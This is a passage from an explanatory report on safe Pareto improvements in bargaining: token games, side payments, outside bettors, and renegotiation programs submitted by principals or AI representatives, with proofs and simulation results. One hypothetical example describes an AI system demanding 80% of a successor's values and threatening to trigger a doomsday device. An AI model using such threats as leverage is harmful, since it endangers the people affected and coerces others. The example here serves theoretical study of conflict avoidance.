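The simplest such promise is to give up an action, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call *disarmament*. In the example of the two robots, the first owner could forbid only theft. Every combination of projects would then be worth more to both owners, but the ban isn't a safe improvement. When robot 1 was stealing, its owner got 1 whenever the robots chose different projects. Under honest use, one of these mismatches is worth 3 and the other 2. Because the ban raises the first owner's payoffs by different amounts, the robots might choose differently. They might have both chosen the first owner's favourite project before the ban, giving that owner 4, but choose different projects after it, giving that owner 3 or less. The ban would be a safe improvement if honest use raised all of the first owner's payoffs by the same amount.

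Improvements of this kind are hard to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that checking whether a given list of renounced actions is suitable is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks have the same structure. Most experts believe that this problem has no fast general solution but is easier than the NP-complete problems. Deciding whether any suitable list exists is NP-complete, even when there are two players and only one renounces any actions.

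The first owner could do better by proving what robot 1 would have done. The owner could then promise that the robot will work honestly on whichever project it would have chosen as a thief. Robot 2 faces the same choice as before with 1 added to each payoff, so both owners gain. But it is difficult to prove a choice that nobody has made. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that this is possible if, for example, everyone knows that a player was going to copy a public figure or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. An AI representative might also provide the proof if both sides can run a fixed copy of it on the original game and record its choice.

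If all the players can reveal their defaults, a safe improvement exists whenever they might reach an inefficient outcome, and a computer can find it quickly. In Chicken, for example, the companies could agree to take turns if they would otherwise collide, and to change nothing else. If only one player can reveal its default, finding an improvement is NP-hard. It may be even harder than that, because it requires ruling out every response by the others that would leave somebody worse off.

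The companies must choose their defaults without considering the agreement. If a company knows that a collision will be replaced by turn-taking, daring gets it 3 instead of 1 when the other company dares, and 5 instead of 3 when the other swerves, so it always dares.

### A game of announcements

A *token game* avoids this problem because the players make a new choice with real consequences. Each player writes down a word, such as "Dare" or "Swerve", and both reveal their words at the same time. The words matter only because the players have agreed in advance which actions each pair of words will lead to. To prevent either player from waiting to see the other's word before choosing, both can first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their word. If the agreement calls for a lottery, they can use a cryptographic coin toss that neither controls, and anyone can check afterwards that they followed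 the result.

In November 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld added payments to token games. Their main example, Chicken with Concede, is the warehouse companies' game with one more action for the second company. The second company can concede, for instance by handing over the whole yard, which gives the first company 8 and the second nothing.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
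| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second company always earns more by swerving than by conceding, so its representative never concedes and the two sides play ordinary Chicken. But conceding creates a total payoff of 8, while ordinary Chicken creates at most 6. The companies can use the extra 2 by signing a contract for a token game that turns every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5, so that -9 becomes -2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and 5 stays 5.

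| Announcements | What the companies then do | Payment | Final payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare, Swerve** | The second concedes (8, 0) | The first pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| **Swerve, Dare** | The second concedes (8, 0) | The first pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Swerve, Swerve** | The second concedes (8, 0) | The first pays 4 | 4, 4 |
| **Dare, Dare** | Both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12 | None | -2, -2 |

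In the last row, each company expects 5/12 × (-9) + 7/12 × 3 = -2. Every difference between payoffs is halved, so the game has the same structure. In both versions, a representative does better to dare if it thinks the other has less than a 1 in 6 chance of daring. A company that was sure of winning the dock still gets 5, and every outcome improves either for both companies or for the one that would have got less.

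In the desert dispute, rival claims could be harmless because the commissions acted on a false payoff. Here the players act on their true payoffs, so a clash has to hurt. No agreement that treats the companies alike can make it hurt less than it does here. Suppose each payoff *v* becomes *mv* + *b*. A company that would have got 5 must not get less, so 5*m* + *b* ≥ 5. When both swerve, the companies can't share more than 8, so each gets at most 4 and 3*m* + *b* ≤ 4. Together, these give *m* ≥ 1/2. A clash is then worth *b* - 9*m* ≤ 4 - 12*m*, which is at most -2.

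The desert agreement also gave both parliaments a reason to appoint hawkish commissions, and DiGiovanni points out that agents will refuse to join an improvement that encourages others to demand more. The token game gives the companies no such reason, because the chance of a clash at which a tough and a mild representative are equally good choices is 1 in 6 with or without the agreement. Benefits outside the game can still make the agreement encourage daring. If daring also earns a company a reputation worth 0.5 in later dealings, the company will dare when it puts the chance of a clash below 21% without the agreement, or below 25% with it.

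The agreement has a weakness, because both companies will want to cancel the lottery after a clash. They could instead have the second company concede and split the 8 equally. If they expect to do this, announcing Dare earns 4 against Dare and 5 against Swerve, while announcing Swerve earns 3 against Dare and 4 against Swerve. Both then announce Dare and get 4, so a company that expected 5 is worse off. The agreement therefore needs an enforcer that will carry out the lottery even if both companies object. Letting each company take the other to court is not enough, since neither would sue.

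### Efficient outcomes as fixed points

Whether a token game can help depends mainly on which of the likely outcomes are already efficient. A safe improvement must leave the payoffs of an efficient outcome unchanged, which makes the outcome a *fixed point*.

Fixed points also restrict how the other outcomes can change. To preserve the game's structure, each of a player's payoffs *v* must become *mv* + *b*, with the same positive *m* and the same *b* for all of them. If this formula leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged. If it leaves only one unchanged, an *m* below 1 lowers the payoffs above it, and an *m* above 1 lowers the payoffs below it. A safe Pareto improvement can't lower any payoff, so a player with one fixed payoff can gain only if it is that player's best or worst.

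In a plain token game, the players can agree on actions and lotteries but not on payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that, with two players, a safe improvement always exists if lotteries over the full game can improve on every outcome the players might reach by default. It never exists if two or more of those outcomes are efficient and have different payoffs. If the efficient outcomes among them all share one payoff profile, a safe improvement exists when that profile is either the best or the worst for each player, and none exists when it is intermediate for both. When it is intermediate for only one player, whether a safe improvement exists depends on whether the other player's payoffs can rise on their own.

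Their example of a successful plain token game is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. Each country can claim the disputed part or the full seaway, including the other's waters, and can do so by announcement or with its navy. Announcing a claim to the disputed part strictly dominates both ways of claiming the full seaway, so the countries consider only claims to the disputed part. If both announce this claim, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets -10.

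One option the countries reject is for both to claim everything but only one to send its navy, for payoffs of 8 and -1. These total 7, more than any outcome they would reach by default. By mixing the two versions of this outcome, one for each country, the token game can turn every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. For example, choosing the version that favours the first country two times in three gives payoffs of 5 and 2 instead of 5 and 0. A naval clash is replaced by an even chance of war or peaceful announcements, worth -4 to each country. The 2025 version of the paper gives -5.5 for this case, which does not fit its own formula.

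Chicken with Concede has no plain improvement. The outcome worth 1 to the first company and 5 to the second is efficient, so an improvement can't change either payoff. For the first company, 1 lies between -9 and 5, so all its other payoffs must stay the same too. The second company's best payoff is 5, so its lower payoffs could in principle rise towards 5. But after a clash, the agreement would have to give the first company -9 and the second more than -9, and no outcome or lottery in the game does so.

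The companies can get around this if they can destroy something of value, which economists call burning money. A lottery could give each company -5 after a clash, and the first company could then destroy value worth 4, which returns its payoff to -9. This lets the agreement move each of the second company's payoffs up to two sevenths of the way towards 5. At that limit, its payoffs of -9, 1 and 3 become -5, about 2.1 and about 3.6.

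Such agreements benefit only one side. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if a two-player game has no plain improvement, destroying utility cannot help both players. It helps one player if exactly one of the payoff profiles they might reach by default is efficient, and that profile gives the player its highest payoff while at least one other gives it less. The first company loses nothing by signing, but it has no selfish reason to sign. After a clash, it would have to destroy its own property for the other's benefit.

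A computer can quickly find token games with lotteries for any number of players, with or without destroyed utility. It can also look for the one that maximises, for example, the smaller of two players' expected gains, even if the players have different forecasts. Sometimes there is no best agreement because any agreement can be improved. This can happen when the gains grow as the payoffs move closer together, but the game would lose its structure if the payoffs became equal.

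If the players want to avoid lotteries, each pair of announcements must lead to a single outcome of the original game. This guarantees their exact payoffs instead of averages, but far fewer improvements are possible. The search is still quick for any fixed number of players, because a few payoffs determine each player's formula and a computer can try all the possibilities for those payoffs. With many players and a compact description of the game, the problem is NP-complete.

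### Payments between the players

Side payments can divide the total payoff in any way, so only its size matters. With payments, the fixed points are the outcomes with the highest total payoff in the full game. In Chicken with Concede, none of the outcomes the companies might reach by default has the highest total, so both can gain.

Payments can even help in games where no action is dominated. Suppose nobody can concede, but the first company values the dock a little more, so it gets 6 instead of 5 when only it dares. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this game Asymmetric Chicken and show that the companies can agree on the following token game.

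| Announcements | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare, Swerve** | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| **Swerve, Dare** | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Swerve, Swerve** | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |
| **Dare, Dare** | -9, -9 | -6, -9 |

If the second company would have won the dock, the first takes it instead and pays 4 in compensation. If both would have swerved, the first company gets the dock with probability 0.6, they take turns otherwise, and the first pays 1.2. If they would have clashed, the talks collapse with probability 0.88, the first company gets the dock otherwise, and the second pays 1.2.

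The outcome worth 6 to the first company and 1 to the second has the highest total, 7, so it is a fixed point. The first company's best payoff is 6, and the agreement moves all its other payoffs a fifth of the way towards that. The second company's payoffs can't change, because 1 is an intermediate payoff for it. The first company can't share its gain by paying the second a fixed fee for signing, because it would then get less than 6 when it would have won anyway.

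In the report's original Chicken, payments don't help. The payoffs (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) all add up to 6, the highest total, so each company has three fixed payoffs and the formula can't change any payoff, including the -9 each company gets in a clash.

For any number of players, an improvement with payments exists if none of the outcomes they might reach has the highest possible total payoff. If some do, a player can still gain when it gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes and that payoff is its best or worst, but not its only one.

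### Selling the risk of a clash

The companies in ordinary Chicken cannot keep the value that a clash destroys, but they can sell it. Suppose they agree to take turns at the dock whatever they announce, and to settle their announcements in money. They create a security, a financial contract that pays its holder 24 if both announce Dare and nothing otherwise.

| Announcements | Payment to the holder | Payment between the companies | Payoffs before the sale price |
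|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare, Dare** | 12 from each | None | -9, -9 |
| **Dare, Swerve** | None | The second pays 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve, Dare** | None | The first pays 2 | 1, 5 |
| **Swerve, Swerve** | None | None | 3, 3 |

The companies face the same payoffs as in the original game, but no longer risk losing the lease. They sell the security before they play and split the price equally. A buyer who expects each representative to dare with probability 1/6 expects a clash with probability 1/36 and values the security at 24/36 = 2/3. Each company then gains 1/3 whatever happens. A company that was sure of getting 5 can now expect 5 1/3, and two companies that would have played the mixed equilibrium can expect 3 each instead of 8/3.

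Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the buyer an *outside bettor*. If the bettor pays what the security is worth by its own forecast, the companies' expected total by that forecast is the highest the game allows. Competition between bettors with the same forecast would push the price up to that value. Even a very unsure bettor should pay something, since the security never requires its holder to pay anything further. The scheme fails only if the bettor is certain the security is worthless, as it would be if every outcome the players might reach already had the highest total.

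The scheme is the reverse of buying insurance, because the companies receive a fixed sum in advance and pay the bettor if they clash. The bettor may lose money and so needs a forecast of whether they will clash, but the companies don't have to agree with that forecast or with each other. Owing the penalty to a third party also makes it more credible. After a clash, the companies would like to cancel the payment of 24, but the bettor has no reason to let them. The companies must be able to pay, so a careful bettor might ask each to deposit 12 in advance.

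The sale must not affect how the companies play. They make no other commitments beforehand, since they could raise the price by committing to strategies that make a clash more likely. The bettor does nothing except buy the security, because it would profit from provoking a clash. An escrow account keeps the price secret until the companies have played, so that neither can learn about the other's plans from a high price, which would suggest that the bettor expects both to dare.

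If no outsider is willing to estimate the probability of a clash, two pairs of companies in separate disputes can exchange securities. When one pair clashes, it pays the other pair the value that the clash would otherwise have destroyed. Neither pair needs to forecast clashes, but each receives an uncertain sum instead of a fixed one.

### How often improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared these methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three by three to nine by nine actions, with payoffs between 0 and 1. In the table below, the gain is the increase in the players' combined payoff under the best improvement, assuming that every outcome that survives elimination is equally likely. Games without an improvement count as zero.

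| Method | Games with an improvement | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeing on a single outcome or lottery** | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| **The same, with payments** | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| **Changed objectives** | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| **Changed objectives, with payments** | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| **Plain token game** | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| **Token game with destroyed utility** | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| **Token game with payments** | 46.3% | 0.151 |

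Combining token games with payments does especially well, but in 71% of the games where it works, only one player can gain, as in Asymmetric Chicken. The combination lets both players gain in 13.3% of all the games, compared with 8.1% for token games alone.

Random games also include many in which the players have little to dispute. The chance that one outcome is both players' favourite is 1 in 9 when each has three actions, 1 in 81 when each has nine, and about 4% across all the games. The players don't need a token game to agree on such an outcome. These cases probably account for many of the improvements that every method finds.

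The frequencies depend on which actions one expects players to rule out. If players also never take an action that some random mixture of their other actions strictly dominates, the frequency rises from 9.0% to 13.5% for plain token games and from 46.3% to 51.6% for token games with payments. Drawing the payoffs from a bell curve instead gave similar overall results. The experiments did not include the scheme with outside bettors, because it was already proven to work in nearly every game.

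### Payments and the choice of an improvement

When there are more ways to improve a game, the players have more to disagree about. In Chicken with Concede, the companies could simply add 1 to every payoff instead of using the formula 0.5*v* + 2.5. A clash would be worth -8 instead of -2, but a company that wins the dock would get 6 instead of 5. A company prefers the flat bonus if it expects more than 3 from the original game, and the formula if it expects less. Even if both prefer the flat bonus, they can disagree about how to split it. The agreement would be just as safe if one company got the whole extra 2 and the other got nothing.

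To measure this problem, Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked at each player's favourite improvement in every random game. The first three columns below show percentages of all games. The last column covers only games where the favourites differ. It shows the average share of a player's greatest possible gain that the player gets under the other player's favourite.

| Method | Only one player can gain | Both can gain, same favourite | Both can gain, different favourites | Gain under the other's favourite |
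|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed objectives** | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% | 46% |
| **Changed objectives, with payments** | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% | 7% |
| **Plain token game** | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 15% |
| **Token game with destroyed utility** | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 14% |
| **Token game with payments** | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 9% |

Payments make it harder to choose a token game because they let the players shift gains directly from one to the other. When both players can gain from a token game with payments, their favourites differ in 63% of cases, compared with 39% without payments. A compromise under the Nash bargaining solution still gives each player, on average, 62% of its greatest possible gain with payments and 68% without.

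Real companies could misstate their private forecasts, which these figures don't account for. In Chicken with Concede, a company that fears a clash might still ask for the flat bonus, because asking for the milder clash would reveal its fear.

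## Programs that renegotiate a failed outcome

The safe improvements described so far do not require the principals to forecast how their representatives would play. In the program games of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, by contrast, each principal has beliefs, possibly wrong, about which program the other will submit, and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. They ask whether each principal, without any joint agreement, would choose a program that can repair a failed outcome.

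### How a renegotiation program works

A *renegotiation program* has two parts. The *default program* is the one the principal would otherwise have submitted. The *renegotiation rule* gives each outcome a replacement that must be at least as good for both players.

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, respond to it as the default program would.
2. If it is, work out which outcome the two default programs would produce against each other.
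3. Apply both renegotiation rules to that outcome and compare the replacements.
4. If the replacements are the same, play this side's part in the replacement. If they differ, play this side's part in the default outcome.

There is no endless regress as long as the default programs finish, because step 2 runs only the defaults.

In the Scheduling Game, the two principals prefer different slots and get nothing if their assistants choose different ones. Suppose the default programs are "always choose slot 1" and "always choose slot 2", and both renegotiation rules replace a missed meeting with slot 3. Each program recognises the other, finds that the defaults would clash, and checks that both rules give slot 3. The assistants therefore meet in slot 3, and each principal gets 1 instead of 0. If one default had instead chosen the other principal's favourite slot, the assistants would have met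 there and the rules would have changed nothing.

The outcome that replaces the failed one can be far from ideal. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a half share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands but replace the doomsday outcome with a struggle for control in which nobody uses the device.

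### Why a principal would choose to renegotiate

Suppose the first principal has settled on a default program and is deciding whether to add a renegotiation rule. There are three cases.

- If the other program doesn't renegotiate, hers acts exactly as the default would.
- If both programs renegotiate but their replacements differ, both play their defaults.
- If the replacements match, she gets at least as much as she would have by default.

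She therefore never loses by adding the rule, whatever she believes about the other program. She expects to gain if she sees any chance of a match that makes her strictly better off.

The first two cases assume that the other side won't punish renegotiation. Its program must respond to a renegotiation program as it would to the default program inside. The flexible program from the Scheduling Game doesn't, because it gives way only to a program whose text is "always choose slot 1", and adding a renegotiation rule changes the text. It would then choose slot 2, and the first principal would get 0 instead of 3. The second principal would get 0 instead of 1, so he has good reason to make his program check only the default part.

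DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the principals are certain there will be no punishment, but a principal can have reason to add the rule without that certainty. Suppose adding it turns a missed meeting into a meeting in slot 3 with probability *m*, and leads to punishment that turns a meeting in slot 1 into a missed one with probability *x*. Her expected payoff then changes by *m* - 3*x*, so she should add the rule if *m* is more than three times *x*.

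This approach also addresses what Oesterheld has called a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. In the desert dispute, the new instructions are better for both parliaments than telling their commissions to play the original game, but a parliament might have preferred some third instruction to either. DiGiovanni explains that renegotiation can start from any program, so the instruction a principal likes best becomes the default, and the rule improves on that.

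### When the proposed replacements differ

Renegotiation fails if the first principal's rule replaces a missed meeting with slot 1 and the second's replaces it with slot 2. Because the replacements differ, both assistants play their defaults and miss each other. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a 2024 summary of the work, gives the example of two countries that would both rather hold a lottery for a territory than fight over it. One insists on odds that reflect its chance of winning the war and the other on even odds, so they fight.

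DiGiovanni and colleagues make such failures less likely by letting each program accept a set of replacement outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule called a *selection function* must choose an outcome that is efficient within the overlap.

Suppose the first principal accepts slots 1 and 3. If the second accepts slots 2 and 3, they meet in slot 3. If he accepts all three, the overlap contains slots 1 and 3, and the selection function picks slot 1, which is better for the first principal and no worse for the second. Accepting slot 3 as well protects her against a missed meeting, and she can still get slot 1, her favourite.

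However, adding an acceptable outcome can leave a player worse off. Suppose her program accepts only a lottery that gives slot 1 with probability 0.8 and no meeting otherwise, which is worth 2.4 to her and 0.8 to him. If she adds slot 3, she does better against a program that accepts slot 3 but not the lottery. But against a program that accepts both, the selection function might pick slot 3, and she would get 1 instead of 2.4.

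She can avoid this loss by making her set depend on his, including slot 3 only when he rejects the lottery. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this *conditional set-valued renegotiation*. Each program reads how the other's set depends on its own before the programs look for an overlap.

The principals also have to use the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing one doesn't reopen the original dispute, because any outcome the principals can reach under one function is also available under another. If a function tends to favour the other side, a principal can accept fewer outcomes to compensate. Agreeing on a function is then like agreeing on a programming language, and one side can name the function. The argument depends on each side expecting the other to bargain equally hard under any function.

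### The guaranteed minimum

The *Pareto meet minimum* consists of each player's lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes of the base game. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each principal's lowest payoff among these is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1), the same payoffs as meeting in slot 3.

The name comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who used *Pareto meet* for the set of outcomes that give every player at least this much. Rabin, and later Vasco Santos, showed that players who talk before a bargaining game get at least this much in equilibrium, where each knows the other's strategy. DiGiovanni and colleagues obtain the same minimum for players whose beliefs about each other may be wrong.

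They do so by having each player accept a few more outcomes. Take any outcome that the programs would otherwise reach. A player's *projection* of it consists of the outcomes that

- give the other player exactly what it already had, or its Pareto meet minimum if that is higher
- give the player itself at least as much as it already had, and at least its own minimum.

After a missed meeting, the first principal's projection contains slot 3, slot 1 and the lotteries between them. All of these give the second principal exactly 1. The second principal's projection contains slot 3, slot 2 and the lotteries between those. The two projections share only slot 3.

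The theorem concerns subjective equilibria, in which each program is best given its owner's beliefs. If some player gets less than the Pareto meet minimum in such an equilibrium, there is another equilibrium in which the players submit the same programs with their projections added, and everyone gets at least the minimum.

1. Treat a program that never renegotiates as a renegotiation program that accepts nothing. This changes no outcome, because nobody punishes renegotiation.
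2. Fix a program the second player might submit, and let *a* be the outcome it would reach with the first player's program. Add the first player's projection of *a* to the outcomes the first player accepts.
3. If the second player accepts nothing in that projection, the result is still *a*.
4. If the second player does accept something in it, the overlap grows, but only by outcomes that are at least as good as *a* for both. The selection function must be *transitive*, which means that adding such outcomes cannot lead it to pick something worse than *a* for anyone. So the first player does at least as well as before.
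5. This holds against every program the first player considers possible, so adding the projection never lowers its expected payoff. The same is true for the second player.
6. Suppose both have added their projections and someone still gets less than the minimum. The two projections of that outcome overlap in an outcome that gives both players at least the minimum, so the programs would have moved there instead.

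Steps 2 to 4 also require the first player to be certain that the second won't punish it for adding its projection by accepting fewer outcomes. The theorem further assumes that the players can use lotteries to reach the outcomes in the projections, and that they add outcomes when doing so doesn't change their expected payoff. This last assumption matters little if a principal sees some chance that the other will accept slot 3 and nothing better for her, since she then strictly gains by accepting it.

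The table applies the definition to several games from earlier sections and to one from the 2024 summary, the Costly War. In that game, two countries can divide a territory worth 100 however they like, but each loses 50 on average if they go to war.

| Game | Payoffs if bargaining fails | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|
| **Scheduling Game** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Chicken** | -9, -9 | 1, 1 |
| **Costly War** | -50, -50 | 0, 0 |
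| **Crane dispute** | 0, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Chicken with Concede** | -9, -9 | 1, 0 |
| **Desert dispute** | -3, -3 | -5, -5 |

In Chicken, each company's worst efficient outcome is to give way and get 1. The guarantee therefore makes a clash no worse for a company than giving way, and each company gets 10 more than it would from a collapse. No pair of actions gives each company exactly 1, but a joint lottery can do so on average if the talks collapse with probability 1/6 and the companies otherwise take turns giving way.

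The guarantee can be very unequal. In the crane dispute, the second company has only 6 hours of work, so every efficient division leaves the first company at least 6 hours. But one efficient division gives the first company all 12, so the second company's minimum is zero. Adding a way to surrender can also lower the guarantee. In Chicken, the option to concede reduces the second company's minimum from 1 to 0, less than it could secure by swerving.

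In the desert dispute, the guarantee is worthless. A country that invades an unarmed neighbour gets 5 and the neighbour gets -5, which is worse for the neighbour than war. This outcome is still efficient, because no other outcome gives the invader as much. The guarantee prevents the worst conflicts only where each side would rather give in completely than fight. If both countries could first rule out any outcome in which only one of them has an army, the minimum would rise to (0, 0), which is better for both than war.

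### Why the guarantee goes no higher

Two principals who meet in slot 3 could do better by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each. But the first principal could lose her favourite slot by accepting the coin toss.

Suppose she accepts slots 1 and 3, and thinks the second principal will accept slot 1 with probability *r* and otherwise only slots 2 and 3. Her expected payoff is 3*r* + (1 - *r*) = 1 + 2*r*. If she also accepts the coin toss, a program that would have accepted slot 1 has a reason to reject it, because it gets 2 from the coin toss and only 1 from slot 1. She then gets at most 2, so she does better without the coin toss if *r* is above 1/2. If the second principal has similar beliefs about her, neither accepts the coin toss and they meet in slot 3.

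Projections avoid this problem because they never give the other side more than it already had, except to raise it to its minimum. The second principal can't use them to get more than 1, so he has less reason to hold out.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding more rounds of renegotiation, each starting from the result of the last, does not necessarily raise the guarantee, even if every round has to make both players better off. Suppose each player expects that, as long as it concedes a little each round, the other will keep raising its offers until it has conceded almost everything. Each player's best plan is then to make tiny concessions and wait. If both do this, they finish only slightly above the Pareto meet minimum.

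The bound is therefore *tight*, meaning that no higher payoff follows from the same assumptions. The result holds for any number of rounds in games where at most one player can get its best possible payoff. It depends on fairly specific beliefs, and players who are less optimistic about each other's concessions may well agree on an efficient outcome.

### A fallback that weakens the incentive to agree

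The assumption that nobody will respond to a projection by accepting fewer outcomes has turned out to be doubtful. Suppose the second principal expects the first to accept only slot 1. He accepts it too, since a payoff of 1 is better than nothing. If she adds slot 3 to what she accepts, he gets 1 whether or not he accepts slot 1. He then loses nothing by rejecting slot 1, and even a small chance that she would settle for slot 2 gives him a reason to reject it. If he does, her payoff falls from 3 to 1 because she offered him a fallback.

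DiGiovanni credits this objection to Lukas Finnveden and agrees that the algorithm needs reworking. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but principals have less reason to hold the beliefs it requires. The likely repair is for the first principal's program to accept slot 3 only if the second principal's program has not become more demanding in response to the fallback. Rejecting slot 1 would then lower his payoff by 1, as it did before she offered the fallback. DiGiovanni thinks this should work but has not yet confirmed it formally.

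Another objection is that a principal has a reason not to renegotiate if it expects the other side's program to demand more from any program that does. The other side might choose such a program because it fears that a program reacting to fine details of its opponent's code could be exploited. Its program might instead react to a crude fact, such as whether the opponent's program renegotiates at all.

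### Harder bargaining because failure costs less

The theorem compares a program with the same program after its owner has added a projection. It does not cover how the prospect of renegotiation might change which default programs the principals choose.

Suppose each warehouse company chooses between a default program that always dares and one that always swerves, and both know that renegotiation will turn a clash into (1, 1). If a company thinks the other's default dares with probability *p*, it expects

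- from daring: 5(1 - *p*) + 1*p* = 5 - 4*p*
- from swerving: 3(1 - *p*) + 1*p* = 3 - 2*p*

With renegotiation, daring is better whenever *p* is below 1, rather than only when *p* is below 1/6. Both companies now have reason to dare, and if both do, each gets 1, compared with an expected 8/3 in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. The ability to repair a clash can therefore leave both companies worse off.

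A more generous fallback would make the problem worse. If a clash led to taking turns, worth 3 to each, daring would be strictly better than yielding even against an opponent certain to dare. With the Pareto meet minimum as the fallback, a company facing such an opponent gets 1 whether it dares or yields, so it gains nothing by daring. It still has an incentive to dare if it thinks the opponent might yield.

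The token games of Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by preserving the whole game's structure, but they can improve ordinary Chicken only if an outside party buys the risk of a clash. Renegotiation needs no outsider because it changes only the clash outcome, but this also makes daring more attractive.

A principal might therefore agree to renegotiate only with a partner whose demands have not grown. DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways to define this:

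- *Participation independence*: the partner demands what it would have demanded if the principal had not been willing to renegotiate.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: the partner demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the principal would not be willing.

Suppose an AI system demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part in renegotiation, but it chose 60% because it expected renegotiation to soften any conflict. If it had known that the other side would refuse to renegotiate, it would have demanded 50%. The system satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

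When principals choose their programs simultaneously, participation independence holds automatically, because neither can react to the other's choice. The companies that always dare in the example above satisfy it, so it does little to prevent harder bargaining. Foreknowledge independence would rule out their behaviour, but it is much harder to verify. The other side would need to know what a company would have demanded under different expectations, and the final program may not show this. Whether principals should insist on foreknowledge independence is an open question.

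One possible safeguard is to decide who will set the demands before anyone sets them. If a developer first gives its AI system a surrogate goal, a failed negotiation can harm that goal even if it doesn't harm the principal, so the system has no reason to demand more than it would if failure were still as bad for the principal as before.

### What the programs must recognise

Renegotiation programs can make different demands and contain different default programs, so they are less brittle than programs that cooperate only with an exact copy. But each must recognise that the other is a renegotiation program and distinguish its default program from its renegotiation rule. A program that behaves the same way but has an unfamiliar structure may be treated as one that does not renegotiate. Developers could solve much of this problem with a shared template.

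The repaired algorithm would need more than a template, because each program would have to establish what the other would have accepted without the fallback. A program can establish this by reading the other's code, but a language model's prompt may not determine the model's behaviour precisely enough. In the 2026 model of AI bargaining, DiGiovanni mentions that AI systems might develop software that separates their demands from their willingness to renegotiate. Verifying a surrogate goal might be easier than checking a long list of hypothetical responses, but this has not yet been tested.

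The programs renegotiate only if every company submits a renegotiation program and their acceptable sets all share an outcome. If one of three companies submits an ordinary program, the other two fall back to their defaults.

The theorem also assumes that the principals choose independently and don't treat their own choices as evidence about each other's. Two companies whose programs come from copies of the same AI model might violate this assumption, since a copy that decides to accept less can expect the other to do the same. The order of moves may also matter, because a company that commits first may hope to influence the other's program, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* reports unpublished work suggesting that players who move in turn would still choose to renegotiate, but only under stronger assumptions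 about their beliefs and with partners who satisfy participation independence.

The principals must also know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that programs which disclose private information conditionally could relax this requirement, but they do not prove it.

The 2026 bargaining model drops several of the other assumptions. Its agents need not maximise expected utility or be able to verify complicated hypothetical behaviour. They can commit at different times, make partial commitments and gain new abilities over time. The model describes the choices these agents face but does not establish a minimum payoff for them.
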